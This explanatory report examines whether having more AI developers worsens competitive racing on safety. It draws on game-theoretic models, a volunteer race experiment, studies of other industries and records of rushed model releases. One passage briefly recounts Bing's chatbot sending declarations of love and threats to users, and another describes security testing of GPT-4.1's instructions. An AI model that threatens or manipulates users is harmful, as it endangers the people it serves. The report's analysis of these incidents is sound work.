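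Jensen and colleagues also find that cheaper computing power can raise or lower safety. When identical labs can afford more of everything, they become safer only if the extra safety research more than offsets the added danger of a stronger system. Knowing the number of firms would not be enough to predict the effect.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the effect of another developer depends on what that developer wants. A cautious public project can improve matters, partly because it encourages private firms to be more careful.

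### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan's model allows the most direct comparison between having fewer labs and having a smaller prize for speed. It covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab accepts another month of delay if the month lowers the total danger by more than a certain hurdle. For $N$ identical labs, Gan derives a hurdle of

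$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Here $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ is how strongly arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. If one rule set the pace for all the labs, the hurdle would be only $r$.

With three labs, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the shared hazard for 0.5, and the contest for the remaining 7.5. The shared hazard raises the hurdle because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Gan chose $\kappa$ so that labs would put half of their computing power into capability research. With that value, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

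| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, speed matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

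Halving the importance of speed lowers the risk slightly more than removing one of the three labs. Removing the reward for speed lowers it to 12 percent with all three labs still in place. A single lab would face the same hurdle as labs under one rule, so a complete merger would lower the risk to 6 percent. In this scenario, separate ownership without a contest adds six percentage points, and the contest adds another 63. Separate ownership accounts for a larger share of the problem in Gan's milder scenario, where racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

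The two causes reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores most of the danger it creates responds more strongly to any reward for speed. If each lab had to count all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk in the main scenario would fall from 75 to 33 percent.

These results come from an imagined scenario. The 75 percent risk and the 18-month takeoff are judgements from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. No value of $\kappa$ makes the labs put half of their computing power into capability research if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or if racing carries a risk below about 12 percent. The results are evidence only about the capability race, because product launches earn the labs nothing in the model.

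The main version of the model assumes that adding a lab doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given pace. In another version, Gan assumes that each new lab adds its own danger. Labs then don't necessarily race harder as their number grows, and the contest's part of the hurdle is largest with three labs. The overall risk still rises with each lab added, from one to five, so the industry can become more dangerous even as each lab becomes more careful, as in the opening example.

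Gan also describes an arrangement that keeps the labs separate but removes their reason to race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would move the whole industry forward. The labs would then slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. In practice, publication falls short of this because labs keep some work private and publish the rest late, and findings also reach foreign rivals.

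### What happens when one lab slows down

UChicago Harris reports that, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds a weaker effect. If one of three labs adopts the common rule's pace, the other two reduce the share of their computing power spent on research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

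Whether rivals slow down when one lab shows restraint depends partly on how many labs there are. Gan finds that when one of $N$ labs shows a little restraint, the others slow down only if the prize is more than $N(N-2)$ times as large as what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. Otherwise, they speed up. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, it must be more than three times as large, and with five, more than fifteen times.

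Requiring more safety research does not remove the incentive to race either. In the main scenario, each lab uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety. If every lab had to devote 25 percent, the racing labs would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power by taking it from customers. The risk would still fall, to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule on speed. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not speed, not to stop the race.

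### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one pace and keeps to it. When companies can react to each other, how soon they learn what their rivals are doing matters. Fudenberg and Koh extend their two-company model by adding a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it. During the lag, the rival cannot see the new capability, and the system produces neither profit nor danger.

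A longer lag gives a company that cheats a bigger lead, so at moderate levels of danger, an agreement to develop slowly can hold only if the lag is below some limit. Suppose a company's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers it by 30 percent a year. Suppose also that safety research advances at half the companies' full speed, companies discount future profits at 25 percent a year, and the disaster rate is constant whenever a deployed system is ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then puts the limit at about five months if the annual disaster rate is 11 percent, and at more than two years if it is 15 percent. Below 10 percent, no agreement holds, however short the lag. Above 25 percent, an agreement can hold at any lag.

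Policies that slow product competition can therefore make the capability race harder to slow. A mandatory six-month test before release would lengthen the lag unless someone could report on unreleased systems during the test. In the 11 percent case, the longer lag would make an agreement to slow the capability race impossible to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the lag by reporting progress before deployment.

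Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams can create a higher overall risk when they know more about their position in the race. In their model, each team makes a single choice, so a team that learns it is slightly behind can use the information only to cut safety and overtake. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can use such information to punish cheating. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Emery-Xu and others in which revealing capabilities usually lowers risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

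### Winning customers through safety

In Tsoy's model, firms such as the travel agencies with chatbots get ahead by investing in safety, because fewer accidents mean lower costs. This differs from the models so far, in which a company gets ahead by neglecting safety.

Tsoy's formula for each firm's profit shows how competition strengthens this incentive. Suppose two firms sell similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical), and each unit costs them half the most any buyer would pay. If one firm cuts its costs by a tenth through fewer accidents, its profit rises by 36 percent and its rival's falls by 13 percent. More than a third of the gain comes at the rival's expense. Two firms maximising their joint profit would not count that part as a gain, so competing firms invest more.

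Tsoy compares competing firms with the same firms acting together, not with fewer firms, so the comparison does not show that more firms mean more safety. In the example, a given cut in costs is worth about 30 percent less to the firm that makes it when there are five firms instead of two, because each firm sells less.

In the economic model, a minimum safety standard raises safety whether it applies to the firms or to the language-model provider, which has weaker incentives for safety. But a strict standard lowers profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The main model has only one provider, so it is of little use for understanding competition between frontier developers.

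### Why the models disagree

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan, and Tsoy all describe firms that take business from one another. They reach different conclusions about safety mainly because they assume different things about how firms take that business and who bears the losses when a system fails.

| Model | What a new firm adds | How a firm gets ahead | Who pays for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
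| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, as restated by Bova and colleagues | Another team with its own capability | By cutting safety | Every team |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A further division of the same resources | By moving resources from safety to speed | Everyone |
| Gan | Another lab with its own computing power | By doing more capability research | Every lab |
| Tsoy | Another product for the same consumers | By lowering costs, including those of accidents | Mainly the firm that has the accident |

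The last column best explains the disagreement. Being safer than its rivals gives a firm an advantage if the firm that has an accident bears the harm, but not if a failure ruins everyone, because then its safety protects its rivals just as much.

Assumptions about where a new lab's resources come from matter mostly for policy. If the lab takes its chips and staff from existing labs, a merger recombines them and may leave more for safety. If it brings new resources, the industry's total research grows, and a limit on each lab's speed no longer determines the total danger.

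The models that predict a more dangerous race with more labs also hold the prize for being first fairly constant as labs join. In a real market, new competitors may shorten every lead and make it less valuable, as the arrival of cheaper AI models that match the recent frontier seems to have done. In Gan's formula, going from three labs to four raises the hurdle for a month of delay from 8.3 to 10.6 percent. But if the fourth lab's arrival also halved the importance of speed, the hurdle would be about 5.8 percent, and each of the four would race less hard than the original three did. None of these models estimates how entry changes the prize, so they cannot settle whether a more crowded industry races harder in practice.

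### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think a race is unavoidable often call it a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. An unenforced promise to slow down is then worthless, because each side gains by breaking it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that this description is wrong if the danger is large enough.

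The post considers two sides that can each build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, or refrain. Let $W$ be the value of winning with a system under control, $D$ the loss if the winner's system escapes control, and $q$ the chance that it does. If neither side builds, both get zero. A side that builds alone can expect $(1-q)W-qD$, so it prefers to refrain along with its rival once

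$$q>\frac{W}{W+D}.$$

The threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and it falls to 1 percent if disaster is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a "stag hunt", in which each side wants to do what the other does, as in Choi and colleagues' fear-driven race. An agreement can then hold if each side is confident that the other is keeping it.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, reach a similar result for two countries. Their game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the expected gain from accelerating alone is larger than the expected loss from the added risk. Suppose arriving first is worth 100 and arriving second 20, and a country that accelerates alone has a 70 percent chance of being first. Acceleration by either country lowers the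 expected value for both by $c$. If neither accelerates, each has an even chance of being first and can expect 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect $76-c$, which is more than 60 when $c$ is 10 but less than 60 when $c$ is 20.

If the other country is already accelerating, however, the cost does not affect the decision. A country can expect $60-c$ if it joins in and $44-c$ if it does not, so it joins in no matter how large $c$ is. The same cancellation keeps firms racing in a crowded market. It happens here because Abraham and colleagues assume that a second racer adds no danger. If the shared cost were 20 with one racer and 40 with two, a country facing a racing rival could expect 24 by holding back and 20 by joining in. Holding back would then be better whatever the rival did.

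The forum post also assumes that only the winner's system can cause the disaster. In a reply to a comment, the writer accepts that if a loser's system could cause one too, both sides could refrain without any assurance over some range of high risks. Several dangerous systems are bad for the public, as in the opening example, but they also give each developer a stronger reason not to add another.

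The post correctly argues that fear of losing cannot turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because the value of losing does not appear in the threshold. But that fear still makes cooperation harder. Suppose winning is worth 1, disaster is worth −9, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If losing is worth −1, a side should refrain from racing as long as it thinks the other is at least 44 percent likely to refrain too. If losing is worth −5, that minimum rises to 71 percent. How terrible it would be to lose is therefore a reason for better verification, but it does not show that an agreement is impossible.

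Another objection is that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which a payoff table for a single simultaneous choice leaves out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives this as one reason to reject the prisoner's dilemma, which it treats as a central part of the case for racing.

Companies may also disagree with the public about which game they are playing. An essay in TIME pointed out that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, while the companies' researchers and investors might care a great deal. When the risk of disaster is low, the two evenly matched companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model face no dilemma, because both earn more by racing and neither counts harm to outsiders. Assuring each company that the other would wait would therefore not stop the race.

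If assuring labs that their rivals will hold back could stop a race, having more developers makes that assurance harder to provide. Suppose a lab will hold back only if it is at least 71 percent confident that all its rivals will too, and it thinks each rival is 90 percent likely to do so. The lab holds back if it has one rival, but with four rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them hold back is only 66 percent, so the lab races.

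## Measured effects: a laboratory race and other industries

So far, labs that race out of fear of their rivals appear only in models. An experiment can test whether people behave that way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a race for "technological supremacy".

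### The rules of the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs. Their average age was 28, and 44 percent were South African.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe move moved a company forward one step, and an Unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediate points. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, and games averaged between nine and ten rounds.

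These sums were much smaller than the prize. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But winners and tied players, unlike losers, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

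The table gives the points a player could expect from a game of nine rounds under each maximum risk.

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both players always Safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe** | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| **Both players always Unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **Always Safe against a rival who is always Unsafe** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A single Unsafe move turns a tie into a win at little risk, so players have a very strong incentive to be slightly less careful than their rivals. In the 60 and 90 percent groups, two players who both play Unsafe to the end lose most of the payoff they could have had. In the 10 percent group they lose nothing, so Unsafe play there is not really a race to the bottom.

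### What went with Unsafe choices

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. They added the 10 percent group later, and its players were significantly less careful than those in either other group. So raising the maximum risk sixfold lowered Unsafe play by about eight percentage points, and raising it further had no effect. This is a weak response to a risk that players bore entirely themselves. Real companies might respond just as weakly to higher liability, although they have much more than £2 to lose.

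Players who were more willing to take risks in a task before the game were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race. In that task, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

The opponent's last move mattered more. In the main regressions, the odds of an Unsafe choice were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, doubling the odds means choosing it two thirds of the time. The evidence is weaker in the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be riskier than others throughout. There, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds by only about a third for a player who had just chosen Safe, and the estimate fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

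The paper's title is about falling behind, and players who were behind did tend to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. But the effect depended on what had just happened. The registered regression implies these chances of an Unsafe choice for a player with average risk preferences in a typical pair:

| | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both chose Safe last round** | 69% | 62% | 55% |
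| **Both chose Unsafe last round** | 54% | 61% | 68% |

Players who were behind took more risks than leaders after two Safe moves, as the title suggests, but leaders took more after two Unsafe moves. The effect of position after two Safe moves is statistically significant in only one of the main regressions, and barely (p = 0.048). Players also often get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so position partly reflects what kind of player someone is. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these analyses were exploratory and do not isolate the effect of one round on the next.

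To explain the pattern, they built an evolutionary model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. It contains four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When players reliably copy higher-earning strategies, always Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10 percent. At 60 percent, the copying strategy that opens with Unsafe does best, and at 90 percent the one that opens with Safe does. The volunteers were much less consistent, and the model fits their choices best when imitation is weak and players often switch strategy at random. None of the four strategies depends on who is ahead, so the model's fit provides little evidence about the fear of falling behind. The model also doesn't estimate how many volunteers used each strategy.

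### What volunteers cannot show about companies

Every player had exactly one rival and the same prize to win. The experiment shows how people behave once they are in a race, but because no group played alone or for a smaller prize, it cannot measure how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. It also cannot separate product competition from structural competition.

An Unsafe move endangered only the player who made it, so volunteers had more reason to be careful than a company whose accidents hurt outsiders. But a volunteer who suffered a setback lost a couple of pounds and still kept £2 for taking part, while a company that causes an accident can lose its customers and be sued, and its directors and safety staff can lose their jobs. Volunteers also had to decide within two minutes, whereas companies can argue about such a decision for months, internally and with each other.

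The most important difference may be that the players could see their rival's move, position and accumulated risk after every round. An AI company that wants to match its rival's caution mostly has to guess how cautious the rival is, and it may guess too low.

Even so, the experiment weakens the explanation that races happen because reckless people run the companies. Volunteers with ordinary attitudes to risk chose Unsafe more than half the time, and more often after a rival had chosen it.

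### Scientists who fear being scooped

Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and several teams may be working on the same protein without knowing it. Whoever publishes first gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this field to study haste because the quality of its work can be measured. A public database, the Protein Data Bank, records how sharp the experimental data are, how well the proposed structure fits them and how many implausible angles it contains. It also holds dates that let Hill and Stein estimate how long a team had worked on the later stages of a project.

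Hill and Stein studied 20,434 newly solved protein structures. They used facts available before the work was finished, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein, to predict how many citations each structure would attract. Proteins with high predicted citations are the ones scientists most want to solve. Those at the 90th percentile were about 60 percent more likely to be in a close race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished them more than two months faster, and the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

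Attractive proteins might be harder to solve. Adjusting for their size hardly changes the result, but size does not capture every difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore compared ordinary labs with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish fewer than one in five of their structures in a journal, so they have less reason to care about coming first. The two kinds of team did work of similar quality on unattractive proteins, but quality fell faster in the ordinary labs as the proteins became more attractive. The difference was 0.4 standard deviations, or roughly 0.2 ångströms on the sharpness measure. The average in the field is 2.2 ångströms, and drug designers want 2.5 or better.

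The genomics groups are the closest comparison in these studies to AI developers that coexist without racing. They worked in the same field as the racing labs, used the same methods, and spent slightly longer on the more attractive proteins. The quality of their work still fell a little as attractiveness rose, either because those proteins are harder or because the groups care somewhat about credit. But the groups chose different proteins on average and differed in funding and purpose as well as in their desire to be first, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of racing.

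In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein also asked some structural biologists to imagine that another team was almost certainly working on the same project, and others to imagine that this was very unlikely. Those who imagined a likely rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but they planned only 3.4 percent fewer quality checks. The 309 people who answered were about a tenth of those invited, and scientists may be reluctant to admit that they would skip checks. If the answers are accurate, expecting a rival shortens projects much more than it reduces the number of checks. A company could likewise run all its planned tests in less time and find fewer problems.

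The reward for publishing first is smaller than this haste might suggest. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that the losing team gets 21 percent fewer citations, so the winner gets about 56 percent of the two teams' combined citations. In the 30 percent example from Choi and colleagues' model, a company could rush out of fear only if it expected more than 81 percent of the market. Scientists probably rush for a smaller share because publishing a blurry structure does them little harm.

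### Hospitals with more rivals

In 2006, the English government began letting patients choose where to have hospital treatment. The state set the prices, so a hospital could attract patients only by offering better or quicker care. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) studied 162 hospitals, each with about 68,000 discharges a year, and compared how results changed after the reform where patients had several hospitals within reach and where they had few.

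Patients in the areas with more choice became less likely to die and went home sooner, at no extra cost. *Death by Market Power* links a 10-point rise in an index of market concentration to a 2.46 percent increase in the death rate after heart attacks. This increase is proportional, so a death rate of 10 percent would rise to about 10.25 percent.

The 2006 reform gave patients much more freedom to move between hospitals that had been near each other for years. Nearby hospitals then had a reason to compete, although none of them gains by being first. Competition improved care most where several hospitals were close together.

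People having heart attacks rarely choose their hospital, yet they seem to have benefited from competition between hospitals. A plausible explanation is that a hospital trying to attract patients who do choose also improves staffing and management for everyone else. But Gaynor and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still dispute the effect of competition on health care.

### Inspectors with more rivals

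Cars in New York State must pass an emissions test, which private garages carry out at a price fixed by the state. When a polluting car passes, its owner benefits but its exhaust harms people nearby. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010.

Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, taking their repair business with them. Among cars of the same model and age with similar mileage, each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. About 93 percent of cars passed overall. Bennett and colleagues estimate that nearby competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes in four years, or about 2 percent of the number of failed tests. The effect is small, but it might do considerable damage because a few very dirty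 cars cause most of the pollution.

Several details suggest that garages were bending the rules to keep customers:

- More neighbours did not make stations more lenient if they tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university.
- Competition had almost no effect on luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.
- It also had almost no effect on cars from 2001 onwards, which had to meet a stricter version of the test that was harder to cheat.
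- New stations responded to each additional rival about four times as strongly as established ones. With no rivals nearby, however, they were stricter than established stations, and they became more lenient only with five or more.

Bennett and colleagues do not claim to have proved causation, because garages choose where to open, and areas with many garages might differ in ways the data do not record. Still, any such difference would also have to explain why the effect disappears for captive customers and for tests that are hard to cheat.

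The stations that tested only their own vehicles are the best evidence in these studies for separating the effect of the number of firms from the effect of rivalry. They also had other stations nearby, but those stations could not take their customers. In this market, the number of firms mattered only when customers could leave. The stricter test also removed the effect without closing or merging any garages.

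### Software companies that share a flaw

One flaw can affect products from many software companies, for example because they all use the same piece of code. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, used the number of companies sharing a flaw to study how quickly each one releases a repair, known as a patch. They found that companies patch faster when rivals in the same market share the flaw, and also when companies in other markets share it. When one company publishes a patch, attackers can learn from it how the flaw works and exploit it in the other companies' products, so each company has reason to hurry even if the others don't compete for its customers.

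The evidence on whether competition makes software companies release patches faster is mixed. Competition gives them a reason to patch quickly, because customers want patches and a slow company looks bad beside a faster rival. But among web browsers, which are free to users, companies patched faster in more concentrated markets between 2009 and 2018, although this effect weakened when one company was very dominant.

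Patching speed also doesn't measure how many flaws a product had at launch. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents a model in which being able to repair software later gives a company a reason to release a buggier product sooner. When two companies compete in the model, the one whose product customers value more always releases earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, then spends more on repairs. Competition can therefore reduce testing before launch while improving safety after sale.

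### Racing to be first and competing for customers

The four industries differ in which kind of competition varies and in who wants the quality that the researchers measured.

| Industry | What varies | Do customers want this quality? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Protein structures** | Mainly how much a team cares about being first | Yes, but most of the credit goes to the first team | Lower quality where being first matters more |
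| **English hospitals** | Number of nearby rivals, once patients can choose | Yes | Fewer deaths with more rivals |
| **Emissions testing** | Number of nearby rivals | No, most want to pass | More lenient tests with more rivals |
| **Software patches** | Number of companies with the same flaw | Yes | Faster patches with more companies, except among browsers |

Having more firms can raise or lower safety. Hospitals and emissions stations both work at fixed prices and compete for nearby customers, yet more rivals made hospitals safer and emissions inspections worse. The most obvious explanation is that patients want to survive, while drivers want their cars to pass. In Tsoy's model of rival firms that sell AI services, more competition also raises safety when the customers themselves suffer from the accidents.

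The protein study suggests that a race to be first can lower quality even when users want high quality. A scientist who needs a high-resolution structure for drug design would gladly wait a few more months for it, but has no way to reward the team that takes the extra time. The study covers only one field, however, and no second study of racing here shows whether the effect also appears in an industry where firms sell something.

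The emissions results count against the view that only the rush to release is harmful, because competition lowered safety even though stations gained nothing by testing a car first. The results also do not show that having several firms is harmful in itself, since stations with captive customers were unaffected. The harm came from competition for customers who wanted less safety. A mandatory testing period would not prevent this, because each company could wait its three months and then release the more permissive product.

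### How far this carries over to AI

Hospitals provide the best evidence on how competition affects failures that hurt the customer. But English patients received information about hospital quality, and deaths after heart attacks are common enough to compare between hospitals. Buyers of AI systems have much less information, so competition should mainly improve the safety they can observe. It may also improve safety they can't observe where the same work improves both, as seems to have happened for heart-attack patients.

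Emissions tests are a better guide to externalities. A person who wants a chatbot to write a fraudulent email is like a driver who wants a polluting car to pass its test, since both want a business to allow something that harms other people. But most AI customers do not make such requests, and a well-known developer has more to lose from a scandal than a garage does. The size of the effect also cannot be applied to AI, because it was measured among thousands of small businesses that all sell the same test.

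In AI, too, the first rivals might have the largest effect. In Bennett and colleagues' data, a station's first nearby rival had about three times the effect of an average one, and rivals after about the sixth had little effect. If AI developers followed the same pattern, merging five companies into four would remove only about a sixth of the leniency. A government would need to create a monopoly to remove all of it, and would then lose whatever competition contributes to the safety that customers want.

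Garages may be a closer analogy for AI auditors than for AI developers. Like a garage, an outside auditor that an AI company chooses and pays has a customer who wants to pass. Bennett and colleagues cite similar evidence from finance, where credit ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market. Many competing auditors could therefore test less strictly than a few would, unless someone other than the developer picks the auditor or the tests are hard to manipulate.

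The protein study resembles frontier AI in that rival teams work in secret and decide for themselves when a project is ready. But the mistakes in rushed protein work were reversible. Other scientists later solved many of the poor structures again, which recovered about three quarters of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. AI companies can often repair a model too, and the software evidence gives some reason to think that competition would make them do so sooner, but some of the harm their models cause could be permanent.

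None of the four industries combines a race to be first with rare disasters that mostly harm outsiders, and an industry that did would be very hard to study in the same way. Suppose rushing doubled the chance that a new model causes a serious accident, from 1 to 2 percent. A researcher would need about 2,300 rushed releases and as many careful ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by ordinary statistical standards. Bennett and colleagues could detect a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point because they had 28 million tests. Frontier developers could cut their testing for years without causing an accident, and no one could tell from the accident record whether the cuts had been safe.

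## Release records: testing time, safety reports and withheld models

Accidents are too rare to count, so the evidence on how frontier developers behave is mostly about effort: how long they tested a model, what they published about the tests, and whether they ever held a model back. Most of it comes from the companies or from employees who spoke to journalists, and both have reasons to slant their accounts.

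### Bing and Bard in 2023

Google had a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it as a product. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, CNBC reported that Google's leaders had told staff the company must move more cautiously than a start-up, because a chatbot's mistakes would damage Google's reputation. Less than two months later, on 6 February 2023, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. The next day Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology.

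Both launches went badly. Bard made a mistake about a space telescope in Google's own advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot sent declarations of love to a New York Times columnist and threats to other users. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns.

Google opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tried it beforehand had called it a pathological liar, and that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled a risk assessment that advised against the launch. She replied that senior managers had jointly decided on a limited, experimental release.

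Google's chatbot launch is the closest AI has to a before-and-after comparison. Google held its chatbot back while no rival had a popular one, then launched it within four months of ChatGPT. Rivalry very probably brought the launch forward. But ChatGPT both gave Google a new competitor and started a race for search users, so the episode cannot separate the effects of structural competition from those of product competition.

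Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into Bing while OpenAI was still testing the model. OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name five weeks later, on 14 March, after about six months of safety work. A developer's long testing period protects the public less if a partner can launch the model first.

### GPT-4o in one week

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The previous summer, the company had promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported, citing three anonymous sources, that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush a new test for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders.

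OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4o took one week. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and quotes one source as saying, "We basically failed at the process." Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reports that a member of the team responsible for the tests described the schedule as squeezed and said the team was rethinking its approach. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, an OpenAI spokesperson admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners.

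Both sides therefore accept that the schedule was tight but disagree about whether the work suffered. Google's conference is a plausible reason for the date, but the employees blamed their own leaders' deadline, and those leaders may have had other reasons for choosing May. GPT-4o was a smaller step than GPT-4, so it arguably needed less than six months of testing. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card, which reports the model's safety tests, in August, nearly three months after the launch.

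### From months to days

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess new models. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, who also described fewer resources and less thorough tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reports that the company had previously allowed months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI.

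OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. That could explain much of the fall in testing time. A computer can put thousands of standard questions to a model overnight, and a team can reuse tools it built to test earlier models. Automation helps less with finding dangers that nobody has thought of yet. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

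Surveys by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, allow a rough check on what happened next. The institute asks companies for the longest continuous access that any outside tester had before release. In its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), OpenAI reported two to three weeks for GPT-5, and Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the next *AI Safety Index* cited here (July 2026), both companies reported two to three weeks, OpenAI for GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

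OpenAI's longest window therefore stayed about the same between these two releases, while Google's shrank. The figures are compatible with the Financial Times report, since a company can give one favoured tester three weeks and the others three days. They also don't measure how long the company's own staff had to test. Google's figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is not fully comparable, because its outside testers delivered interim findings before the launch and continued testing afterwards.

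Companies do not always control how much outside testing they get. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, chose not to test GPT-5.5 directly because it was short of capacity and was already working on a longer project with OpenAI.

### Late and missing safety reports

In 2025, three well-known models reached users without a safety report.

| Model | Released | Safety report | Company's reply |
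|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 25 March | 16 April | The first release was experimental |
| **GPT-4.1** | 14 April | No separate system card | The model was not at the frontier |
| **Grok 4** | 9 July | 20 August | No official explanation; an adviser said that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, and TIME reported that 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside experts had tested the model. Its answers to the Future of Life Institute support the claim about outside testing, listing Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers.

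A company that publishes a safety report late may still have done the tests on time. But the delay prevents customers who choose a model at launch from using the results. A bank choosing a model that week, for example, cannot reward a developer for better test results if they have not been published.

OpenAI's reply about GPT-4.1 depends on what counts as a frontier model. Jurinčić of SplxAI, a security company, saw less of a difference than OpenAI did between a frontier model and a modified version of an existing one, because OpenAI itself kept comparing the two in its marketing. CyberScoop reported on SplxAI's tests, which compared GPT-4.1 with the older model it was meant to improve on. Instructions written for the older model worked less well at keeping GPT-4.1 secure, and the team needed four to five hours to write effective new ones. A customer who switched models without rewriting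 the instructions could acquire new weaknesses that no safety report had described.

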